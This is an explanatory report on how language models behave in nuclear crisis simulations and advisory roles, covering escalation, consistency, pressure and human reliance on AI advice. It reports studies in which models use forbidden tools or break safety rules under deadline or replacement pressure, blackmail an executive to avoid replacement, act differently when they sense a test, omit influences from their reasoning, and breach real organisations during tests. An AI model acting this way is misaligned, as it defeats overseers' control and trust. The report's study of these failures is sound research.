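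The experts used "rational" to mean measured and methodical, which is different from consistently pursuing a goal. They complained that the model's moves did not always serve a clear purpose, such as its proposal for a UN conference on the Arctic environment. It also got facts wrong, offering Poland favourable terms on gas exports that Russia does not make. The exercise was a single game with an old model, but it shows that a model can sound like a careful strategist even when its moves lack a clear purpose.

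Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six models with graduate students in simulations about the Arctic, the Middle East, Taiwan and an American wildfire. For each country or organisation, players chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options. In the first round, the models matched the students' choices between 25 per cent (Grok) and 54 per cent (Gemini) of the time. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent, about as often as random choices from those menus would match (17 to 33 per cent).

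This decline is hard to interpret because the two groups did different tasks. The students saw and discussed the results of the first round before making their second choices. The models had to choose for every actor in both rounds at once, so they had no first-round results to react to.

Both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round. Nothing had happened yet to provoke the models, so either the second menu offered harsher options or the models expected a crisis to get worse. Their explanations most often cited stability and de-escalation, so an official who read only those could easily miss that the recommended actions were growing more severe.

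### Why do the models escalate?

Panda and Reddie blame the models' training texts. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve, and much less has been written about how to step back or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, while officials mostly express their doubts in private. A model trained on public documents would therefore learn a distorted picture of how leaders think.

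League and Dawson give an example of models repeating their training texts. In a set of Napoleonic war games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the situation. But training texts alone can't explain why their nuclear players avoided war in two set-ups and not in the third. More plausibly, the texts describe many ways to behave in a crisis, and the prompt influences which one the model follows. Payne's prompts mentioned "escalation control" and an "action rung", which could easily steer a model towards Kahn's ideas.

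League and Dawson suspect that the objective explains the escalation instead. If Red's only aim is to settle the dispute on its own terms, a compromise counts as failure, which makes the prize indivisible in Fearon's terms. The prompt for Payne's mineral race did this explicitly by specifying that the winner would take all. A model that escalates under such instructions may be doing what the user asked rather than showing a preference for war.

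Yet objectives cannot explain why different models behaved differently in the same scenario. When Claude played Gemini in Payne's alliance scenario, the game reached the level of strategic nuclear threats and ended after 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game stayed at or below level 125 for 40 turns.

A fixed menu could also encourage escalation by presenting a nuclear strike as an ordinary option every turn. In Payne's game, a third of the options were nuclear, and the scoring rewarded whoever escalated further. Such a menu effect is plausible because Buchanan and Foster found that an irrelevant third portfolio changed models' choices between the other two. But a menu is not necessary for nuclear use, since League and Dawson's players wrote their own moves in all three set-ups and still used nuclear weapons in the last.

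Payne thinks that safety training matters too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers reward models for answers that human raters prefer, and raters presumably dislike aggressive answers. Payne suggests that this training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate until a deadline made defeat look certain. Panda and Reddie describe him as blaming the training for escalation, but his argument is closer to the opposite. His explanation would account for why GPT-5.2 held back in open-ended games and tried to spare civilians even in its nuclear strikes. It does not explain what drives a model to escalate once its restraint fails, and Payne acknowledges that outsiders cannot test it without knowing how OpenAI trained the model.

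The evidence fits a combination of these causes best. An objective or scoring rule that rewards winning gives a model a reason to escalate, and training affects how readily it does so. To measure how much each cause contributes, researchers would have to change one at a time:

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Tell one side to win, or let both sides choose their aims | Nuclear use rises mainly when a side has to win |
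| Menu | Offer a list of actions, or let players write their own | Nuclear use rises with the list, whatever the aims |
| Scoring | Reward the higher action, or reward both sides for avoiding war | Models start to make concessions when peace pays |
| Deadline | Announce a final turn, or leave it out of the same scenario | Nuclear use rises near the announced end |
| Training texts | Train a copy of the model further on accounts of de-escalation | Nuclear use falls under every set of rules |
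| Safety training | Compare the same model before and after this training | The earlier version escalates more readily |

League and Dawson propose an experiment that covers the first two rows. It would run one fixed version of one model through a single scenario a few hundred times, combining each kind of objective with each kind of move. With 100 runs of each of the four combinations, an increase in nuclear use from 30 to 50 per cent would be hard to attribute to chance. With only three runs in each of two set-ups, even nuclear use in every run of one and no run of the other could arise by chance one time in 20.

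If the training texts were the main cause, nuclear use should be common in all four combinations. But an experiment with a single model cannot separate the effect of its training texts from that of its safety training. To do that, researchers need either an open-weight model they can retrain or earlier versions of a model from its developer.

### What the games show about human crises

Panda and Reddie argue that games between AI models provide evidence about the models and should not be treated as war games in the usual sense. War games are used to study human judgement under pressure. Players bring their professional experience, culture and attitudes to risk, and can explain afterwards what they were thinking. League and Dawson agree that games between models reveal little about how people would fight, but they expect people and AI systems to make more decisions together, which would make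 the models' behaviour worth studying for its own sake.

Payne thinks models could help researchers explore thousands of hypothetical crises once it is clear where their reasoning resembles that of people and where it doesn't. That is hard to establish because nobody has fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, and the available human comparisons come from other games. Solopova and colleagues used students, who have no experience of governing, and their results give little reason to expect models to match human choices after the opening moves.

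Human players escalate in games too. *The Coming Storm*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes crisis simulations in which most participants felt drawn to escalate even though they expected to gain little from it. League and Dawson point out that war games push players towards action. Experts and students could play Payne's game with the same menu of options, scoring and deadlines as the models. If they also refused every concession, the rules would be a more likely cause of the refusals than anything peculiar to AI.

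## How predictable are AI decisions under pressure?

Suppose an analyst gives a language model the same crisis scenario ten times, and it recommends a blockade nine times and a strike once. In a real crisis, it might still recommend something other than a blockade. Its answer could differ by chance, or because an official describes the same crisis differently. The real crisis could also include something the analyst never tested, such as a deadline an hour away, or the model could behave differently in real use than in a test. Repeating the same prompt measures only the role of chance, so researchers also vary the wording, the situation and the realism of the test.

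### Asking the same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, put every question to eight models five times each. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 short scenarios. Of these, 76 concern how far to escalate a crisis, and 25 each concern arms control, another state's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons. The scenarios leave the countries unnamed so that the researchers could put different states in the decision-maker's place. They varied the states and added sentences that changed the framing, which produced 9,514 prompts and about 380,000 responses.

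In an escalation scenario, the model recommends no escalation, a threat of conventional force, conventional force, a threat of nuclear force, or nuclear force. The nuclear-option rate, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear force, ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats, and Claude never recommended using nuclear weapons.

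All five runs of a model agreed on 43 per cent of escalation prompts, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. On 24 per cent of prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Agreement across five runs is a demanding standard, however, because a model that gives its most common answer 85 per cent of the time will give it in all five runs only 44 per cent of the time. A model with a 5 per cent chance of giving a nuclear answer in each run will give at least one in 23 per cent of sets of five. The results are therefore compatible with models that usually have one clearly most common answer to a prompt. But an official who asks only once cannot tell whether the response is the model's usual one, and 78 per cent of DeepSeek's nuclear answers came from prompts to which it also gave non-nuclear ones.

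Some of the disagreement may come from the order of the options, which the researchers shuffled in every run. In the escalation scenarios this effect was probably small, because the models picked each of the five positions between 17 and 23 per cent of the time. In arms control, where the only options were to cooperate or not, Llama picked whichever came second 65 per cent of the time. This would happen if position alone decided about 30 per cent of its answers.

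A government could remove most of the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, but officials could then mistake a close call for a clear one. A model that would otherwise recommend a blockade 55% of the time would recommend it every time.

### Why the steadiest model was not the most restrained

Gemini gave the most consistent answers in the escalation scenarios. It also recommended both no escalation (58 per cent) and nuclear use (1.9 per cent) more often than any other model. Consistency here means only that a model repeats its answers between runs, so a model that recommended a nuclear attack in the same two scenarios out of a hundred every time could still have a perfect score. Gemini was also the least likely to threaten conventional force. Its preference for the ends of the scale may have made it more consistent by leaving fewer close calls between neighbouring options.

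Restraint in a crisis does not carry over to other nuclear decisions. Gemini declined to cooperate in 69 per cent of its arms-control answers, about as often as GLM, which was among the most forceful models in a crisis. Claude was among the least forceful in a crisis but declined arms-control cooperation more often than five of the other seven models. Tests of crisis escalation alone would therefore have been a poor basis for forecasting decisions about arms control. By contrast, every model almost always answered no when asked whether to build nuclear weapons.

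The list of options explains part of this. When the researchers repeated a sample of prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers. All 14 proposed cooperating on conditions, so when models refused in the main experiment, they may often have been rejecting only the terms offered. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose the extra option in 12 of 64 answers.

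Jensen and colleagues list further limits. Each prompt is a single question, so a model cannot ask for more information, consult an ally or signal privately. Two people from one institution wrote all the scenarios, in English. The results apply only to the model versions tested. The questions have no correct answers, and no human experts answered them. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) therefore warns against treating the results as a ranking of models for nuclear decision support.

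### A different country, wording or language

The models' advice depended heavily on which country they were advising. Across the eight models, the nuclear-option rate in otherwise identical scenarios was 31 per cent for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference a bias, because it may reflect the countries' actual nuclear policies. Pakistan's doctrine threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and some models cited China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first when they advised China. Still, the difference makes tests with invented countries, which most crisis simulations use, a weak guide to the advice a real government would get.

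The added sentences mattered less. One version described the crisis as a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. It increased DeepSeek's nuclear-option rate by 8.3 percentage points, GPT-5.2's by 4.2 and GLM's by 4.1, and made no statistically significant difference to the other five. These increases are not purely a framing effect, because a threat to the state's survival gives an adviser a reason to consider extreme measures.

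Rewording a question without changing its meaning may change a model's answer less than chance does. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models, now several generations old, for advice in their own words on a US-China crisis over Taiwan. They scored the difference between two answers from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. In a separate check, replacing words with synonyms produced an average score of 0.08, and changing the meaning produced 0.37.

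At a temperature of 1, all five models gave substantively different answers to an identical prompt. One pair of GPT-4 answers scored 0.73 for inconsistency. The first withdrew a damaged destroyer and sent no more personnel, while the second spent $200 million on automated defences and let the navy use non-lethal force. Rewording the prompt twenty ways at a temperature of zero caused much less variation, about as much as repeating an identical prompt at 0.2. The paper's abstract says that rewording can cause more inconsistency than sampling, but in its results only bigger changes, such as a different crisis or a different role for the model, had effects that large. The score doesn't measure severity, so two answers could score as very inconsistent yet be equally cautious.

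Newer models are steadier, at least with simple gambles. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered four recent models a sure number of tokens or an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, in dozens of wordings. The sure amount at which GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash switched hardly moved. Claude Opus 5's threshold moved by about 0.9 tokens across most rewordings, and by 1.5 depending on whether it saw the choices together or separately. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable, but its own figures show the opposite.)

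Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are steadier because they more often calculate expected value. This calculation is harder in a crisis, where nobody states the odds. The habit also has a drawback, because the researchers found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol treated each scenario as a purely numerical problem and gave surprisingly little attention to legal or moral constraints.

The language in which a model reasons can have a much larger effect. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the final move in a fictional contest for a resource. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, the rival could not retaliate, and the prompt said that the leadership expected to win. In one version, the model's side was going to win without a launch, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched in 12 of 30 runs in English and in none in Japanese.

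Differences in translation cannot fully explain this result, because the language of reasoning also mattered when Touchent kept the prompt in English. Claude launched 93 per cent of the time when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. The instruction to reason in English also more than doubled the original rate of 40 per cent, although Claude was presumably reasoning in English already. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in at least two-thirds of runs in every language, so language seems to affect only models that launch less often to begin with. Touchent suggests that Japanese texts associate nuclear weapons with their victims more strongly than English texts do, which is plausible but untested.

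### Deadlines, obstacles and rising targets

Wording alone puts only mild pressure on a model. *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) asked eight models whether to comply with a request, refuse it or refer it to a higher authority in 600 situations taken from accident and emergency reports. Each request came in four versions: neutral, urgent, backed by authority, and backed by what colleagues were doing. Depending on the model, the decision was the same in all four versions for 78 to 88 per cent of situations. Each version was run only once, so some of the changes in decision may be due to chance. The most consistent model, the small Llama-3.2-3B, was right only 44 per cent of the time. When three specialist models advised a fourth, agreement across the four versions fell to 67 to 79 per cent.

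Pressure has a greater effect when a model cannot reach its goal by permitted means. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave twelve models tasks in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and two tools for completing them. The instructions warned against one tool and described the harm it would do. The permitted tool always failed, through no fault of the model. The model then received up to twelve increasingly urgent messages about deadlines, money, its own replacement, lack of resources, the prospect of more power, or weaker oversight. It could also safely give up. The table shows how often models used the forbidden tool.

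| Model | No pressure | With pressure | With pressure and a harmless-sounding tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all twelve | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash looked the same without pressure, but under pressure Gemini used the forbidden tool six times as often as Claude. *Capability Is Not Propensity* (2026) proves more generally that two models get the same score if both always refuse an obviously manipulative request, however differently they would act under subtler pressure.

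The longer tests also gave models more chances to misbehave. But if Gemini 2.0 Flash had a constant 3.7 per cent chance of using the tool at each of the 13 stages, the total would have been only about 39 per cent, so repetition alone probably does not explain its 77.8 per cent. The last column also shows how much the models relied on the tool's name, since the warning about its effects stayed the same.

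A model that breaks a rule under pressure need not be irrational. Suppose breaking the rule lowers its utility by 1 unit and finishing the task raises it by 0.8. Under the logit choice rule with λ = 5, the model breaks the rule 27 per cent of the time. If urgent messages raise the value of finishing to 1.2, it breaks the rule 73 per cent of the time, although doing so still lowers its utility by 1 unit. A test in calm conditions cannot show how much pressure it takes to outweigh the rule.

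*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) found the same pattern in everyday tasks. In one, an AI travel agent had to get a user to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without booking a flight, but the fastest train would arrive five hours too late. After checking every train, the agent booked a flight "as an exception". Across all tasks, the share of safety rules that GPT-4o followed fell from 71 to 55 per cent under pressure, while its success rate rose from 61 to 69 per cent. Asking it to review its own plan did not help. Keeping urgent messages and failed attempts away from the part of the system that made the plan reduced the loss of compliance, especially with Gemini 2.5 Pro, where it fell from 22 percentage points to 12.5.

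Performance targets, like deadlines, can lead AI agents to break rules. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), twelve models with demanding targets broke ethical, legal or safety constraints at rates ranging from 0 to 62.8 per cent, depending on the model. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) raised the targets step by step in simulated businesses. Some agents began to break rules they had previously followed, while others never did.

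None of these experiments is about war, and most of the models are from 2024 or 2025. But crises often combine a demanding goal, a deadline and permitted options that are failing, and GPT-5.2 also escalated much further in *AI Arms and Influence* when a game had a deadline. An AI delegate ordered to hold a blockade without firing could face all three conditions within hours, and its record in quiet weeks would be weak evidence of what it would do then.

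### Do stated reasons predict the act?

A model's general statements about what it is allowed to do are a poor guide to its actions. When Sehwag and colleagues asked their models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, over 99 per cent of the answers were no. Some models in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* even judged their own actions unethical afterwards. If an official asks a model in advance whether it would exceed its authority, the answer therefore mainly shows that the model can state the rule.

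The reasoning a model writes just before acting can help predict its decision. In Touchent's English runs of a scenario where no launch was needed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 1 of the 13 runs where its reasoning contained moral words such as "civilians", and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. Touchent chose the words after reading the answers, which may exaggerate the difference, and the words may not have caused the restraint. Jiang and Tang's AI travel agent wrote that it would break a rule before it did, and a supervisor who read its reasoning in time could have stopped it.

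The reasoning a model writes out can be incomplete. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers put hints about the answer into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned this only about a quarter of the time. Reassuring reasoning is therefore weak evidence that a model will act safely, though alarming reasoning is still a good reason to intervene.

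### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked them directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but they answered when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic board game. A government adviser's question would not exactly match either version, so the launch rates might overstate or understate how often a model would recommend a strike in a real crisis.

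Models can also recognize a test without being told about it. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, found that leading models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Claude Opus 4 could blackmail a fictional executive who planned to replace it. It did so in 55 per cent of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of runs where it wrote that the situation was a test. This is a correlation, and the model may not have written down everything that influenced it, but the gap is large enough to make good behaviour in a test hard to trust as a guide to behaviour in real use.

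A test can also affect the real world in ways its designers did not expect. In July 2026, four days after the software platform Hugging Face disclosed an attack, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). That month Anthropic also admitted that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, as the Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

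### Leaders under stress

People are not consistent under pressure either. In *The 1914 Case*, Ole Holsti (1965) analysed the messages that European leaders wrote in the weeks before the First World War. As tension rose, they wrote more about the lack of time. They also came to believe that their enemies still had a choice but that they themselves did not. Jiang and Tang's agents were in a similar position when they broke rules, having run out of permitted options, although language models do not have stress hormones or need sleep.

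Leaders also depart from their stated plans, sometimes towards restraint. In his memoir *Thirteen Days* (1969), Robert Kennedy recalls that the President's advisers had agreed that if the Soviets shot down an American surveillance plane over Cuba, American aircraft would destroy the missile site responsible. When a missile did bring down a plane on 27 October 1962, most of the advisers wanted to go ahead, but the President held back, so a forecast based on the agreed plan would have been wrong.

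It is unknown whether a model is less predictable than a person in the same crisis, because Jensen and colleagues did not put their scenarios to officials. Models are easier to test, since a government can run the same crisis a thousand times with a model but not with a president. But a president's advisers and rivals have usually watched him make real decisions for years, while a developer may replace a model within months, before anyone has seen it in a crisis.

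## Who decides when a leader has AI advice?

Even if an analyst could predict exactly what a model would recommend, the state's decision would remain uncertain, because people choose what the model reads, edit what it writes, and may reject its advice. The data, the model, the staff and the leader can each change the outcome. In the case of the Chinese cargo ship, the model made the mistake, an analyst passed it on in a standard format, and officials later caught it. An article in Lawfare describes AI as part of the process that turns raw intelligence into the assessments an American president reads.

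### How each link can change the choice

The information selected early in a decision process limits what everyone later in it can know. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* reports that during the war with Iran, US Transportation Command, which moves American troops and cargo, used an AI tool to collect State Department cables and summarise those likely to affect its work, such as news about access to bases or airspace. If such a tool wrongly skips a cable, officers never hear about it, so they have no faulty report to check.

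A model can also produce claims that appear in none of its sources. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, a software executive imagines a system that combines records on maintenance, supplies and deployments to predict which units will be least ready over the next 60 days. He is concerned about secrecy, but staff would also find such an assessment hard to verify because no single document contains it.

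Models and staff also affect which options a leader sees. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes one such tool. Every entry on its list of targets is a way to attack, however long the list is. In the invented version of Kennedy's choice, the blockade narrowly beat the strike. If the briefing had omitted the blockade, Kennedy would have ordered the strike, even with the same aims and beliefs.

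The wording of a probability can have the same effect. In that example, the strike becomes the best option once the president believes the risk of war is below 15.5 per cent. If a model estimates the risk at 20 per cent and a staff officer shortens this to "unlikely", a president who takes that to mean 10 per cent orders the strike. Staff can also influence the model by how they phrase the question. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* found that models tend to take more risks when a prompt describes outcomes as losses, so an officer who asks how to avoid losing a base may get a riskier answer than one who asks how to keep it.

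AI also changes how much time leaders have to decide. Transportation Command's tools gave its commander a summary of the previous 24 hours in about 15 seconds, a summary that staff used to spend hours preparing. A leader can use the time saved to check the summary or to act sooner. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) points out that crisis bargaining often requires leaders to slow events down so that tempers can cool. In a Carnegie Endowment article, *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (2024), Chivvis and Kavanagh warn that a group short of time could feel strong pressure to go along with an AI system, even if the group's most experienced members disagree. They also expect AI to shift influence among the State Department, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. An agency whose system produces options first could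 set the terms of the discussion.

### A leader who follows the model 60 per cent of the time

Suppose a leader deciding alone would escalate in 5 per cent of crises of a certain kind, and a model recommends escalation in 25 per cent of them. The leader follows the model 60 per cent of the time and otherwise decides alone. The combined rate of escalation is

(0.6 × 25%) + (0.4 × 5%) = 15% + 2% = 17%.

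The leader gives the order every time, but escalation is more than three times as common as before. With these numbers, each 10-point rise in reliance adds 2 points to the combined rate. The table shows how the result changes with the behaviour of the leader, the staff or the model.

| What happens | Combined rate of escalation |
|---|---|
| The leader decides alone | 5% |
| The leader follows the model 60% of the time | 17% |
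| Time pressure raises reliance to 90% | 23% |
| Time pressure also makes the model recommend escalation in 40% of cases | 36.5% |
| Reliance stays at 60%, but staff reverse half of the model's recommendations to escalate | 9.5% |
| The leader follows 20% of recommendations to escalate and 73% of recommendations to hold back | 7% |

In the last row, the leader still follows the model 60 per cent of the time overall, but is much more sceptical when it recommends force. To predict the outcome, an analyst therefore has to know which recommendations the leader accepts as well as how often the leader follows the model on average.

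A higher rate of escalation can be justified if the model has detected a real threat that the leader missed. Advice can also restrain a leader. If the model recommended escalation in only 1 per cent of cases, 60 per cent reliance would lower the combined rate to 2.6 per cent.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject its advice even when it should be followed. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which the Patriot air-defence system's errors in identifying aircraft, together with a habit of leaving it on its automated settings, contributed to three deaths. An example of algorithm aversion is the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to *What is Human in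 Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain to measure how people use such advice. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from a partly hidden image whether an aircraft was their own side's or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice labeled as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had finished its testing and training.

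How often people switched their answers after AI advice depended on how much they already knew about AI. The rate was 20 per cent among those with the least knowledge and experience, peaked at 25 per cent among those with a little more, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. People who had got every practice round right switched 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got none right. Switching is a mistake only when the advice is wrong, so these figures measure the AI's influence rather than the harm it did.

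Participants also switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. This only weakly supports the idea that reliance rises under time pressure, because those rounds both allowed less time and hid more of the aircraft. In the invented example, a rise of that size would move the combined rate only from 17 to 17.7 per cent. The jump to 90 per cent reliance is an assumption, and no experiment described here shows an effect that large.

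In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the task with 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, the cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the public group about 18 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Cadets also switched their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had finished its testing as when it had not, while the public group switched at similar rates in both cases. Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the cadets' better judgement, but they cannot prove it, and the public group had taken the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

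The same paper reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent, which would mean that training did nothing to reduce distrust. These figures are doubtful because they seem to include rounds in which the AI merely confirmed a correct first answer, so a cadet who had no reason to change that answer would count as having rejected the advice. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in 44 per cent of them, about 519 rounds should have had AI advice, and the paper's percentages are based on 516. If cadets' first answers were right as often as during practice (77 per cent), those who were wrong kept their answer against correct advice about half the time. That is still a lot of distrust, although it may reflect confidence in their own eyes more than suspicion of AI.

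People in more senior positions also hesitate to act on AI advice. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence: Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making*, ran two survey experiments with American national security experts. The experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. A leader who reacted this way would resemble the one in the last row of the table, where scepticism about force keeps escalation low. The same caution would be harmful if the AI had correctly detected preparations for an attack.

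Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 to rate their trust in AI systems with randomly varied features. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for those that shared control with a person. Expected civilian deaths affected trust more, lowering it to 0.47 when they were highest. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." The scenarios described a new military technology that the Army was using in a large war. The results are therefore better evidence of what officers want from a weapon or surveillance system than of how they would treat advice on whether to fight, though Lushenko presents them as evidence about strategic decisions.

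The political scientist Christopher Whyte ran two large simulations with military and policy professionals that came closer to a real crisis. According to a summary by the VCU Wilder School, where he teaches, participants hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence when AI had authority to decide. When it served only as an aid, they behaved much as they would in a crisis without AI. That is reassuring if they were checking the aid's output as carefully as any other source. But it could also mean that people notice an AI's influence less when it only advises, and so scrutinise it less.

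Trust in these experiments varied with training, the system's record and the use of force at stake, so they do not support a general rule that people defer to machines. The aircraft studies also did not test the kind of advice a language model can give, because their AI gave only a one-word verdict. A language model can give reasons, answer objections and rewrite its advice until it suits the reader, and cadets who resist a bare label might be persuaded by a well-written memo.

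### What governments are known to use

The best-documented system is the American military's Maven Smart System, developed by the software company Palantir. It combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that all Marine Corps commands gained access under an agreement of 1 October 2026. American officials say that the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day, and that the military used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the war with Iran, or roughly one every three minutes. Many teams worked in parallel, so this rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on a single target.

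Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. A single system saves staff from reconciling several, but it removes a check, since staff might have noticed an error in one of the old systems by comparing it with the others.

Planning and office work are moving the same way:

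- Transportation Command's specialists built about 33 tools in the first two weeks of the war, and about half remain in use. These figures come from one official, whom Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, interviewed.
- The American commands for the Pacific and Europe have tried AI agents for comparing military plans. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* claims the time saving in its title, but it is an advertisement by the supplier.
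- Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender*, a hostile commentary, says the Pentagon has opened a platform called GenAI.mil to more than 3 million staff and contractors, with versions of Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT.
- A Pentagon pilot will use AI to manage the classification of sensitive information, as Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports. Classification determines who may read a document, so this could affect what later analysts and models have to work with.

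Outside the United States, Kahn and colleagues list Ukraine's Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, which combine battlefield data and make recommendations, and Gospel and Lavender, which Israel has used to propose targets in Gaza. All of these are military systems, so we can learn little from them about how foreign ministries use AI, although diplomatic cables already pass through a military system, Transportation Command's tool.

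Much less is public about the decisions that interest theorists of war. Transportation Command's official said that many details of its other tools are classified. Counts of targets, pages and users also don't show how often commanders accept a recommendation, which the invented example depends on. Outsiders know even less about advice to presidents. In *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?*, de Waal, a specialist on conflict, describes putting the decision to attack Iran to Claude, using only sources from before the war. He says he does not know what the national security adviser, Marco Rubio, told Trump, or whether Trump took any notice.

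### Could leaders become onlookers?

Mazarr argues that leaders could end up with little influence over decisions. When rival governments' AI systems trade dozens of moves a day, a leader who pauses to study one exchange falls behind in the next, and may therefore let the system continue. People also tend to hand tiring and uncertain thinking to AI, which Mazarr calls "cognitive surrender". Leaders could then become "helpless observers" without ever deciding to give up control.

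His experiments also suggested that models can get drawn into a spiral of moves and countermoves even when they identify the risk of escalation. He calls the experiments anecdotal because they covered few models and scenarios. The models were also playing each other, so the results cannot show that a government would leave them in charge.

The opposing view is that leaders will take ideas from AI but make the main choices themselves. Mazarr himself concedes that they may be too proud, and too unsure of the results, to give those choices up. Experiments offer some support for this view, as Whyte's professionals became more cautious when AI was in charge, and Lushenko's officers trusted shared control more than full autonomy. Many important moves are also slow enough for a cabinet to meet, since an army takes days or weeks to deploy. But cyber operations, public statements and changes of alert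 level can follow each other within minutes, so Mazarr's scenario is most plausible for fast moves that need few resources.

Keeping the main choices for leaders is enough only if they can recognise those choices in advance. Suppose an AI system makes 40 small moves a day, and each has a 1 per cent chance of provoking a serious incident. The chance of at least one incident is about 33 per cent in a day and 94 per cent in a week. The leader would still decide how to respond, and could keep every pledge of human control over nuclear weapons, but no person would have decided to start the crisis.

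A leader can lose control of a decision even with time to deliberate. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that people's over-reliance on AI is the main danger and that more autonomous machines are a lesser one. A president with a week to decide could still choose from a list of options that a model wrote, using probabilities it estimated. More time would help only if someone used it to look for options missing from the list or to question the probabilities.

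## Does AI make bargaining between states more likely to fail?

AI bears on both of Fearon's main explanations for war, private information and the commitment problem. It should reduce disagreement about things analysts can count, such as ships and fuel, but it gives governments a new kind of strength to conceal. The commitment problem is harder to fix, because a sudden gain in power can make war rational even when both sides have perfect information.

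### What better analysis can reveal

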